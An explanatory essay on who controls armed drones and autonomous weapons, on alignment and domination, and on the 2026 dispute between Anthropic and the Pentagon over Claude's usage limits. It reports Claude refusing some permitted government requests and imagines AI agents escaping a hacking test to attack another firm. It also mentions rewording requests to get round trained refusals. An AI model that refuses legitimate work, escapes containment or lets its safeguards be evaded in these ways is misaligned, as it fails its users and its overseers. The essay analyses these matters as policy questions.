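# Whose orders armed robots follow, and who is at risk from them

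## Who can give an armed robot its orders?

An armed robot is a machine that carries a weapon and has no person on board. Most fly. A military drone is usually an uncrewed aircraft that someone steers over a radio or satellite link. Other armed robots drive, sail or stay in one place, like the automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Armies use armed robots to patrol, strike and defend bases.

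For anyone near an armed robot, the practical question is whose instructions it carries out. Its controller is the person or body whose instructions it actually follows, whether or not they have a legal right to give them. An outsider is someone the robot can harm who has no say over those instructions, such as a farmer whose fields lie under a patrol route. The controller is hard to identify because several parties partly control the same robot.

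### Remote-controlled and autonomous weapons

Every attack by a remote-controlled weapon is ordered by an operator, a person at a distance who flies or supervises the machine during a mission. The operator watches the camera feed, judges that a truck, for example, is a target, and fires. Nobody orders the individual strikes made by an autonomous weapon.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape or radio signals, and its software compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of one type of military vehicle. If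 the readings match the profile, the weapon strikes.

The ICRC's definition does not require artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. People may call a drone autonomous because it finds its own way to a map coordinate or locks on to a target someone has already chosen, but neither ability alone meets the definition. The Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone in use in Ukraine, is a borderline case. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, a person selects the target and the drone can then carry out the rest of the attack by itself, including the final strike. Under the ICRC's definition, a person has still selected the target, even though nobody need be steering when the drone hits.

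The US military defines autonomous weapons in almost the same words. Its main rule, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), is binding on American forces. As Human Rights Watch (2023) noted in a review, the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive exempts mines, which the ICRC includes. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the word "appropriate" is open to wide interpretation. It does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, called that requirement a myth that Pentagon officials themselves repeat.

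States disagree over how to define autonomous weapons because the definition will determine which weapons any new rules cover. They are negotiating under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026), they agreed in November 2026 to work on an instrument for two more years without a mandate for a binding treaty. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that at the September 2025 session some delegations wanted to define autonomous weapons as those that "identify, select and engage" targets. Including "identify" changes little if it means recognising a thing that fits a profile. But if it means drawing up the profile, the definition would cover only machines that write their own target descriptions, and the ICRC warned that this would exclude many autonomous weapons.

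The word "lethal" caused a similar dispute. The United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine were among those that wanted to keep it. Opponents, including Brazil and Switzerland, replied that the laws of war do not classify weapons by lethality and that an autonomous weapon can also wound people or wreck property. The expert group's draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, kept both words, but a weapon still counts even if its user employs it in a way that kills nobody, or if an operator has set the parameters of the target.

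A machine can still select its targets when a person has told it what to look for, the group's chair said in September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. If the attackers name a category of targets and the system determines which objects within it to strike, the system still fits the description. He contrasted this with attackers picking out a particular formation themselves. On that reading, attackers who specify "that column of tanks" have chosen the target, while those who specify "any tank in the valley" have left the choice to the system. He added that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone with an autonomous mode is therefore an autonomous weapon even if its owners bought it for something else.

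### Control moves to an earlier hour

People still decide to attack when they use an autonomous weapon, but they decide earlier than the operator of a remote-controlled drone, who decides at the moment of firing with the target in view. A commander sets an area, a type of target and a time limit before the autonomous weapon is activated, and the strikes follow from those settings. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, its adviser Neil Davison explains that the person who activates such a weapon does not know specifically whom or what it will strike, or exactly where and when.

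Suppose a commander releases a weapon at six in the morning to attack armoured vehicles in a valley for two hours. There are no civilians in the valley at six, but at twenty to eight a tracked digger drives to a building site, and its outline is close enough to match the weapon's target profile. Someone controlling the attack remotely could have looked at the picture, but this commander had to anticipate the digger when releasing the weapon. According to the ICRC, the commander must therefore judge in advance whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole area and period, allowing for changes that he or she could reasonably foresee. Nobody can do that for a large area and a long period, so the ICRC wants limits on target types, duration, scale and geography, and a human supervisor who can intervene.

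A U.S. Department of Defense directive requires designers to build weapons that finish an attack within the time and area their commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or get further input from the operator.

It is disputed whether careful settings chosen in advance can make up for a person's absence when the weapon is used. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* holds that human input in earlier phases "cannot substitute" for control during use, and suggests running some systems at human speed so that a person can keep up. Turkey told the expert group the opposite in September 2026, saying that references to control should not oblige anyone to keep constant, direct control over every phase of a weapon's use. The place and the target seem to matter more than the principle. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open sea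 rarely surprises its crew, and most autonomous weapons in service have worked in roughly such conditions. According to the ICRC, armies mostly use them where civilians are absent, and almost all have a live supervisor. A weapon that hunts vehicles near a town is harder to predict, and the ICRC sees armies widening both the range of targets and the places where they use these weapons.

The supervisor's role may also shrink. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes an expected shift, set out in American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

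### Who has a hold on the machine

Seven parties can have some power over an armed robot. The commander and the operator belong to the force that uses it. Four more are broadly suppliers: the maker of the machine, the company that supplies its AI model, the provider of its communications network, and the state that permitted its export. The seventh is an intruder. The table shows what each could typically do to a modern drone. It covers technical ability, not legal rights, and a particular design or contract can change any entry.

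| Party | Choose a target? | Stop an attack? | Change the software? | Cut the link? | See the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Yes, through the operator or the mission settings | Yes, if the order reaches the operator in time | Not personally | Yes, by order | Yes |
| Operator | Yes, if the weapon is remote-controlled | Yes, while the link works | Mission settings only | Yes | Usually the video and log of the mission |
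| Maker | No, but it may write the target profiles | Only if it kept remote access | Yes, through updates | Only if it runs the control servers | Only if the machine reports back |
| AI supplier | No, but its model may pick out candidates | Only if the attack depends on a model it hosts | Its own model, if it hosts it | Only the connection to its model | Requests to a model it hosts |
| Network provider | No | Only if the attack needs the link | No | Yes | Times and volume of traffic; content if unencrypted |
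| Exporting state | No | Rarely | Can block the maker's updates | Only if it runs the network | Only if the contract provides for it |
| Intruder | Yes, after seizing the controls or deceiving the sensors | Yes, after seizing the controls | Yes, after breaking in | Yes, by jamming | Yes, after breaking in |

Far more parties can prevent an attack than can order one. A network provider can cut the connection an operator needs to aim a missile, though it cannot aim the missile itself. An exporting state has the most control before delivery, when it can refuse the sale; the US directive makes foreign transfers subject to approval. After delivery, it can withhold spare parts and updates, but this takes months to have an effect and cannot stop an imminent attack.

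The maker has power over an armed robot through its software, because whoever rewrites a target profile changes what the weapon will strike without giving anyone an order. The U.S. Department of Defense requires a new senior review when a change to an autonomous weapon's algorithms or intended targets takes it outside what officials approved, with exceptions such as certain supervised defences against incoming attacks. An intruder can also change the software. Human Rights Watch points out that the department's own list of possible causes of failure includes enemy cyber attacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain, as well as jamming and spoofing. Spoofing, which means feeding false signals to a machine, can send the weapon to the wrong place without changing its software.

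An AI supplier's control over how an armed robot uses its model depends on where the model runs. When OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon, just after the Pentagon's break with its rival Anthropic, it said it would supply its models only through the cloud (remote data centres) and not on "edge devices" such as a drone's own computer. According to Transformer, the reasoning is that a weapon fighting in real time needs its model on board, and that a supplier can easily cut off a cloud connection. Anthropic disputed the premise. Drones can use a small onboard vision model for split-second decisions and powerful cloud models for most of the work leading up to those decisions, so a cloud supplier's model may contribute to a strike without running on the weapon.

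OpenAI also relies on classifiers, programs that screen how customers use a model. An unnamed source with knowledge of the negotiations objected that a classifier cannot confirm whether a human reviewed the decision to strike beforehand. That objection looks right to the extent that the review takes place on the army's own systems, which the supplier cannot see. A supplier in this position can withdraw its product but cannot supervise the attack. This fits with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly telling his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

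The last column of the table matters mostly when somebody later asks what happened. The US directive calls for technology that "relevant personnel" can audit, meaning the department's own people. The table does not include outsiders, either in its rows or among those who can see the record.

### One drone, three wills

An invented case shows how these powers conflict. An army flies an armed patrol drone near a border. The commander is at headquarters and can't control the drone directly, but can telephone its operator. The drone has a remote-controlled mode, in which the operator fires, and an autonomous mode, in which it attacks vehicles that match a profile. A company supplies the AI model that recognises vehicles, and its usage policy, which is part of the customer's contract, forbids using the model to direct attacks.

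Suppose a truck appears and the commander orders an attack, but the operator sees what look like children beside the truck and wants to abort. If asked, the supplier would point to its contract.

While the link to the operator works, who can give an armed robot orders depends on its mode and on where its model runs. Link loss means the robot can no longer receive messages from its operator. When this happens, a drone follows instructions that somebody set before take-off. It may return to base, land, wait in the air for the signal to come back, or continue its mission.

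| Link | Setting | What the drone does | Whose will prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Remote-controlled | Holds fire, because the operator does not press the trigger | The operator's, until the commander puts someone else at the controls |
| Working | Autonomous, model on board | Attacks, unless the operator's abort arrives first | The operator's if it arrives in time, otherwise the commander's |
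| Working | Autonomous, model in the supplier's cloud | Attacks, unless the operator aborts or the supplier shuts off the model | Whoever intervenes first; if nobody does, the commander's |
| Lost | Return | Flies home with its missile | That of whoever chose the preset; the operator gets the wished-for result by luck |
| Lost | Land | Comes down, perhaps where strangers can reach it | That of whoever chose the preset, and then perhaps the finder's |
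| Lost | Wait, holding fire | Circles until the link returns or fuel runs low | Nobody's yet; the quarrel resumes with the signal |
| Lost | Continue, remote-controlled | Flies its route and cannot fire | The operator's in effect, since no order to fire can arrive |
| Lost | Continue, autonomous, model on board | Attacks the truck if it matches the profile | The commander's, as fixed in the settings before launch |

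The supplier's prohibition decides the outcome in only one row. When the model runs on board, the usage policy is a promise by the customer, and the supplier may sue only after the truck has been lost. The supplier can enforce the prohibition if the model runs in the cloud and it knows what is happening.

The two "continue" rows differ because a remote-controlled weapon needs a message to attack, while an autonomous weapon needs one to abort. If contact is lost, the remote-controlled weapon can't attack, but neither the operator nor the commander can call off the autonomous one. If the commander learns a minute later that the children are real and cancels the order, the drone still attacks.

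Rules can govern what a weapon is preset to do when it loses its link. The edition of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive that was replaced in 2023 required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, after losing communications, not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. For such weapons, that rules out the most dangerous form of "continue". The current directive has a similar effect when a weapon cannot keep to its limits. The weapon must then break off or consult its operator, and without a link it can only break off. But a weapon still inside its area and time limits may carry on under that provision. Some builders have designed weapons specifically to carry on without a link. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes a report of weapons programmed to attack without any data connection to the operator,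 a capability the report called "fire, forget and find".

In the patrol-drone case, the commander has the legal right to command in all eight rows. The operator has the technical ability to command in some rows, and the supplier has part of it in one. After link loss, that ability belongs to whoever filled in a settings page before take-off, possibly a technician who does not know about the truck. An intruder who seized the controls would have the ability without the right, and the drone would still carry out the instructions, because it checks whether a message carries valid credentials and stolen credentials pass that check.

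## If a robot obeys perfectly, for whom is it safe?

A drone that obeys an intruder with stolen credentials has not malfunctioned. Suppose engineers fix this and every other technical weakness, so that nobody can break in, the link never drops, and the software never mistakes a digger for a tank. The army then has a robot that does exactly what its controller wants. That robot is safe for the controller, but whether it is safe for a farmer under its patrol route still depends on what the controller wants.

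Reliability can even make the farmer less safe. If the controller wants his village emptied, the villagers' only chance is that the robot gets lost or jams.

### Aligned with whom?

The alignment problem is AI researchers' name for the problem of building systems that do what people want. The researcher Paul Christiano deliberately defined alignment narrowly. In his sense, now usually called intent alignment, an AI system is aligned with someone when it is trying to do what that person wants. He compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to serve an employer. An assistant who buys apples, not realizing that the employer prefers oranges, is still aligned, because the definition concerns motives rather than knowledge or skill. It also doesn't require the employer's wishes to be good, since Christiano treats working out what is right as a separate problem.

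The definition therefore doesn't specify who the employer is. A robot can be perfectly aligned whether its employer is an elected government, a police chief or a warlord. The definition is fine as long as nobody reads "aligned" as "safe for everyone".

A robot may have to take orders from more than one person. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sort cases by how many people delegate a task and how many AI systems they delegate it to. One person relying on one system is "single/single" delegation, and several people sharing a system is "multi/single" delegation. An institution can count as a single person if it is united enough for the system to treat it as one, though they regard it as an open question when that is true. The army with the patrol drone was not united enough, because its commander wanted to attack while the operator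 wanted to abort. Critch and Krueger think it is fairly clear what alignment with one party means, but "considerably less clear" what alignment with several would mean.

Critch and Krueger also doubt that single/single delegation would last. Once one party can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want some control over it, and the people who built it may disagree about how to use it. Its makers will have reason to sell copies, and rivals to build their own. They call this the multiplicity thesis.

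Adding principals (the people a system serves) would help the farmer only if one of them spoke for him. An army, a defence ministry and a supplier could share control of a drone and all agree to strike his valley. Critch and Krueger argue that people who delegate to a machine need to be able to understand what it will do, instruct it, and regain control when instruction fails, for instance by shutting it down. The farmer has none of these abilities, however well the controllers share them.

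### The kindly master

Suppose the controller is decent and never orders a strike on the valley. The drone passes over every morning, and the farmer is unharmed. Does he still have a complaint?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), the philosopher Philip Pettit describes domination as a condition in which other people can interfere in your life more or less at will, and you have no legal or physical recourse. You are dominated even if they never interfere. Pettit recalls the American colonists who objected to a tax of a single penny because a parliament with the power to take one penny could also take their last. Even if Britain ruled them kindly, they were still subject to its power.

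Philosophers who follow Pettit have turned this into a test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls the robustness requirement. To be free of domination, a person must be safe both in the actual world and in possible worlds where the powerful decide they want to interfere. An obedient robot fails this test completely, because its conduct changes whenever its controller changes their mind.

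This test can count too many cases as domination. Any crowd of strangers could in principle gang up on someone, and if that possibility were enough, everyone would be dominated all the time. The encyclopedia's entry gives the example of a professor facing a lecture hall. The students could chase her out, but none of them can count on the others to join in, so she need not worry. A group dominates when it has already solved the problem of acting together, or is about to. Someone who buys a thousand obedient robots has solved that problem, because the robots will act together on the buyer's orders, whereas a thousand men with rifles would have to be willing to.

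Rules can reduce domination even when the weaker party did not write them. The political theorist Frank Lovett argues that any reliable public constraint on the powerful helps. On his account, the farmer would benefit from an enforced rule that drones may not fire within a kilometre of a house. Critics reply that a ruling group can make rules without any input from the people it rules, as whites did under apartheid. Both points seem right here. The rule would give the farmer less to fear, but the people who made it could repeal it without asking him.

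### When is an attack worth it?

Pettit's idea explains why the farmer has a complaint before anyone fires. It doesn't tell him how likely a strike is, and for that a simple model helps. Suppose a side uses force when its expected gain, G, exceeds three costs added together:

G > L + R + P

L is the side's own losses, meaning dead and wounded soldiers and wrecked equipment, plus the political damage from both. R is the risk that its own forces refuse, counted against the gain. P is the penalty it expects from law, politics or retaliation. The numbers below are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and assume a gain of 100.

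| Force | L | R | P | Total cost | Decision | Penalty needed to prevent the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 60 | 20 | 30 | 110 | Refrain | More than 20 |
| Soldiers who rarely refuse | 60 | 5 | 30 | 95 | Attack | More than 35 |
| Robots whose operators refuse as readily as soldiers | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | Attack | More than 70 |
| Robots that obey | 10 | 5 | 30 | 45 | Attack | More than 85 |

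The side with soldiers doesn't attack, because attacking would cost 110 to gain 100. When it replaces them with obedient robots, the same attack costs 45, and the side goes ahead unless P exceeds 85, even though nothing about the quarrel or the people in the valley has changed. In this example, the drop in L or the drop in R alone would be enough to change the decision, though the drop in L does so by a much larger margin.

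The robots also widen the range of things worth fighting over. At a penalty of 30, using soldiers makes sense only for gains above 110, while using robots makes sense for any gain above 45. A disputed hilltop worth 50 would therefore be worth attacking with robots but not with soldiers.

Harm to outsiders has no separate variable. With soldiers, R reflects some of it, since some soldiers refuse to fire on civilians. With obedient robots, it counts only through P. The controller faces the same consequences for an attack that would kill a thousand villagers as for one that would kill ten, unless somebody imposes a larger penalty for the additional deaths. A humane controller would see less gain in killing them, but then the villagers' safety again depends on the controller's kindness.

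### Do robots really make force cheaper?

The model assumes that L falls steeply. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that it does. According to the paper, machine learning already lets armies replace soldiers in many battlefield roles, so fewer of their own soldiers die in an offensive war, and waging one is therefore less politically damaging.

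The evidence is less consistent on whether drones make attacks more politically acceptable. Earlier research found that people support an attack more when drones carry it out. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, suspected that this was partly because participants were imagining different conflicts. Leaders may choose drones when ground troops would be in unusual danger, so a participant who reads about a drone strike may picture a different kind of conflict from one who reads about a raid. In three survey experiments, they led participants to believe that the weather had determined the choice between drones and troops, and found no difference in support between the two kinds of attack.

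That is a problem for anyone who expects voters to support using robots, and it suggests that a fall in L from 60 to 10 may be too steep. But L would still fall, because the experiments measured what the public thinks of an attack, and a government that sends robots also avoids soldiers' funerals and keeps its trained soldiers for the next war.

The model also treats its terms as independent, but they probably aren't. The political philosopher Walzer (2016) argues in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare* that low military risk and low political cost tempt a state to use drones more and more and to relax the rules for using them. He thinks this has happened in the United States, by presidential decision and without public debate. If so, a drop in L can also lower P, because the relaxed rules were part of what would have penalised the state.

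P can also shrink if a penalty becomes less likely, since P can be treated as the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that it is imposed. A penalty of 120 with a one-in-four chance gives the 30 in the table, and the chance would have to rise above 70 per cent before P passed 85. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the chance to fall instead, because with fewer people on the battlefield, journalists and civilian overseers have more trouble seeing what happened and armies can hide war crimes more easily. If it fell to one in ten, P would be 12.

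Still, the public gives some weight to outsiders' lives, at least in America. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog, 2026) describes a survey experiment that randomly varied a military strike's expected civilian casualties, effectiveness and weapon type. Expected casualties influenced support most. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, which discusses the same study, reports that respondents would often accept a much lower chance of success in exchange for fewer casualties.

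So P is not negligible, but it depends on what people believe. The respondents were given a casualty estimate, while in an actual war the figure often comes from the army that did the killing. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's article also finds that the public is more comfortable with force it sees as precise and limited, and warns that this gives states a reason to rely on such weapons below the threshold of major war. A reputation for precision could lower the penalty for each strike and so allow more strikes.

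### Robots can afford to hesitate

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could treat civilians better than soldiers do. A frightened soldier who sees a man reach under his coat may shoot, because waiting could be fatal. A robot has no life to defend, so its designers can make it wait, move closer or even let itself be shot first. It also won't open fire out of rage over a friend's death.

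This argument is serious, but it is strongest for cheap robots. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a manufacturer's price of $2 million to $5 million for the Valkyrie, an uncrewed aircraft designed to fly alongside crewed warplanes. An army with only a few machines that expensive may not risk one to find out whether a man is carrying a rifle or a rake.

Arkin's argument also concerns the harm done in each attack, but the farmer has to worry about the number of attacks too. Suppose a government using soldiers makes 10 attacks that kill 6 civilians each. Robots halve the deaths per attack to 3, but because attacking is easier, the government makes 30 attacks, and civilian deaths rise from 60 to 90. With these invented numbers, robots save lives only if the number of attacks less than doubles, and nobody knows whether it would. Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that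 autonomous weapons will kill no more civilians than conventional warfare does, though they call this optimistic. They still expect the harm from more frequent wars to outweigh the lives saved in any one war.

Roberts notes in *What Star Wars can teach us about the loyalty of robots* that the hope of robots protecting civilians better than soldiers do assumes that the robots' creators act ethically and want ethical robots. Designers choose whether a robot hesitates. A robot that does might save most of the civilians who would otherwise die from accidents and panic in a badly run operation, but if its controller can switch the hesitation off, it would not save civilians the controller means to kill.

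### Should soldiers have to share the danger?

States have good reason to protect their troops, but in 2002 the legal scholar Paul Kahn argued that the better they succeed, the weaker their grounds for killing enemy soldiers become. He called this the paradox of riskless warfare. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have personally done nothing wrong, and Kahn's explanation was that each side endangers the other, so both are defending themselves. If one side fights from a distance and runs no risk, this justification weakens. That side's violence begins to look like policing, in which officers may use force only against particular people for what they have done or threaten to do.

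The philosopher Bradley Strawser took the other side in 2010. He argued that it is wrong to order someone to run a risk of death that achieves nothing. If a mission is justified and a drone can do it as well as a pilot, without endangering more of the wrong people, he thinks the commander has a duty to send the drone. The philosopher Asa Kasher goes further. According to *Distant intimacy: space, drones and just war*, he holds that states must use technology to protect their soldiers even when this increases the risk to what he calls "enemy civilians".

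Strawser's argument is hard to reject if you accept its premises. It would be monstrous to take away soldiers' helmets to make ministers hesitate before sending them to fight. But he assumes the mission is justified, and robots reduce the risk to soldiers just as much when it isn't. Kasher's version is worse for the farmer, since it openly moves danger from the soldiers to him.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept something uncomfortably close to the missing helmets. They want governments to require a significant human presence on the battlefield, alongside the machines, partly so that aggressors continue to suffer casualties. A less grim alternative in the model is to raise P and leave L low. A state can keep its soldiers out of danger without making attacks more attractive if courts, voters or other states make up the difference. In the example, they would have to raise P from 30 to more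 than 85, which is a lot to ask of institutions that the controller may also influence.

### What if both sides have robots?

An attacker can wage war without risk only against a weak opponent. *Distant intimacy* observes that the Predator and the Reaper, the American armed drones it discusses, fly slowly and manoeuvre poorly, and that a middle-ranking air force could shoot them down fairly easily. An attacker has to expect retaliation from an opponent with capable weapons.

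This is deterrence, and it fits the model well. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that a state deters an attacker by showing that the attack will probably fail or that its consequences will be unacceptable. Probable failure lowers G, and unacceptable consequences raise P. Two well-armed states might leave each other alone for these reasons, and perhaps neither would dominate the other. MacRae points out in *Does domination require unequal power?* that if equally powerful parties could dominate each other, describing domination as mastery or subjugation would no longer make sense.

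A threat to destroy robots may not deter much, however. If both armies consist of machines, the loser of a skirmish can order replacements. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore expect robots to make "low intensity" conflicts between equal powers more likely, with a risk that these escalate into broader war. Retaliation deters when it reaches something the attacker cannot easily replace, most obviously cities and the people in them. Peace between robot armies could thus depend on threatening civilians, who are outsiders to the other side's controllers.

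A weaker group that cannot kill an invader's soldiers, because the invader has sent robots instead, may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians in the invader's own country. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call these methods abhorrent and expect them to become more common, because they inflict losses that the group can no longer inflict on the battlefield.

Deterrence also protects only people who have someone to retaliate for them. A minority whose own government sends robots to patrol its district has no army that could retaliate. On Pettit's account, a state that lets one faction control what it does dominates everyone outside that faction.

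### The machine that nobody controls

Much of the public worry about AI is about machines that stop obeying. Suppose a company is testing how well its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) can hack, and the agents break out of the test and attack another firm's computers. Nobody at the company ordered the attack, and nobody there knows about it for the first few days.

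The agents in this imaginary case carry no weapons, and the outsider is the firm under attack. Once the company whose agents are attacking learns what is happening, it will probably want to stop them too, for its own reasons. But when a robot attacks because its controller told it to, the outsider and the controller want opposite things, and only the controller can easily call off the attack.

The remedies differ too. More reliable obedience would keep the agents inside their test, but it would not help the farmer, because the drone obeys someone else.

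On Pettit's account, a machine that nobody controls does not dominate anyone, at least not as a master does. The encyclopedia's entry on domination makes the same point about weather and disease, which can kill people without ruling them. A runaway machine is like a storm in this respect, except that somebody built it and decided how securely to keep it. If a company may run dangerous agents whenever it likes and pays nothing when they escape, the people in their path are at the company's mercy, even though nobody is directing the agents.

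Making robots more obedient may also lead to more of them being used. Critch and Krueger warn that better methods for making one system serve one party could make competing developers more willing to deploy powerful systems. An army that doesn't trust its robots keeps many of them in the hangar. Once it trusts them, it has less reason to hold them back, and more of them will fly over the farmer.

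## What happens when the supplier and the army disagree?

An army's trust in a machine depends partly on the companies that supply it, and those companies may have their own views on how the army should use it. In 2026 the US Department of Defense and one of its AI suppliers, Anthropic, fought over how the department could use Anthropic's model, Claude, first in public and then in two federal courts. Claude is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. The dispute was partly about whether Anthropic could forbid the department to use Claude in weapons.

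Judge Rita Lin recounts most of what happened in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), relying largely on facts that neither side disputed. Like both sides, she uses the name Department of War, which the department adopted in September 2025.

### Two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

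Throughout, Anthropic's usage policy forbade the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The military version of the policy was otherwise looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. Lin found that the department had not regarded the two bans as a security risk before the dispute.

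In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. A supplier that signs such a contract can no longer forbid any use the law allows. That can include an attack by an autonomous weapon, because the Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

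Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On autonomous warfare, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A later model might be reliable enough to remove the first objection, but the legal objection gets stronger as models improve, because a more capable model can watch more people.

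### The ultimatum

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

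If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats conflict, because one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable.

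Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that current technology could not support some uses safely and reliably.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions.

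The formal designations came on 3 March, under two statutes. To justify them in the California case, the government relied on a four-page memorandum by Michael. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if the company believed its limits had been crossed, and that this would endanger soldiers' lives. The day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

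The Pentagon also kept using Claude. Hegseth had told Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the department used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. This makes it harder to believe that officials expected sabotage, although an army at war cannot always replace a tool it distrusts.

### What could Anthropic actually do?

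Michael's warning assumed that Anthropic could switch off its product. That is one of three quite different kinds of power a supplier can have over a customer.

Contract terms are promises by the customer. A car hire company can forbid off-road driving, for example, but it usually finds out about a breach only when the car is returned. Trained refusals are responses that the maker trains into a model before delivery, so that it declines certain requests whoever makes them. Technical access lets the supplier watch, change or shut down the product while the customer is using it.

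| Hold | When the supplier acts | What the supplier needs to know | How an army can get round it | Anthropic's position with Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | After a breach, by complaining, suing or ending the contract | That the breach happened | Break the promise quietly | Two limits, which it could not monitor |
| Trained refusals | Before delivery, during training | Nothing about the particular request | Reword the request, insist on a retrained model, or use another one | Some training remained, and users met some refusals |
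| Technical access | During use | What the customer is doing, unless the intervention is automatic | Run the model where the supplier cannot reach it | None after delivery |

Lin found that the usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect what Anthropic considers harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot affect the model, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

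According to evidence that the government did not rebut, a Claude model does not change once deployed, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change it, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before the department approves it. By the time the case reached judgment, the government no longer defended its claim that Anthropic could interfere in the middle of an operation. It argued instead that a new model might arrive with hidden flaws.

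If the department had breached the policy by putting Claude in charge of an armed drone, Anthropic might have learned of it from a newspaper. A somewhat similar situation arose when an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, in a comment to a software vendor that supported the department. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, based on media reports that Anthropic put in the record. Michael treated the comment as evidence of hostility. Lin noted that the record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or something else, and that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection. A supplier without technical access can do little more to monitor how its product is used than ask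 a contractor.

Claude's trained refusals affected government work. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that, according to the appeal record, Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem in 2025 while using the commercial model. Lin found that Anthropic worked promptly with its partners to fix it.

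None of these requests, as described, was for an autonomous weapon or for mass surveillance. A model trained to avoid violent content will sometimes refuse to help an intelligence analyst whose job involves reading about violence. It may also help with a request that the contract forbids if the request looks harmless. If asked to mark every truck in a photograph, it cannot determine whether a person will check the marks before a missile is fired. Trained refusals were therefore a poor way to enforce these limits, whether or not machines should refuse orders.

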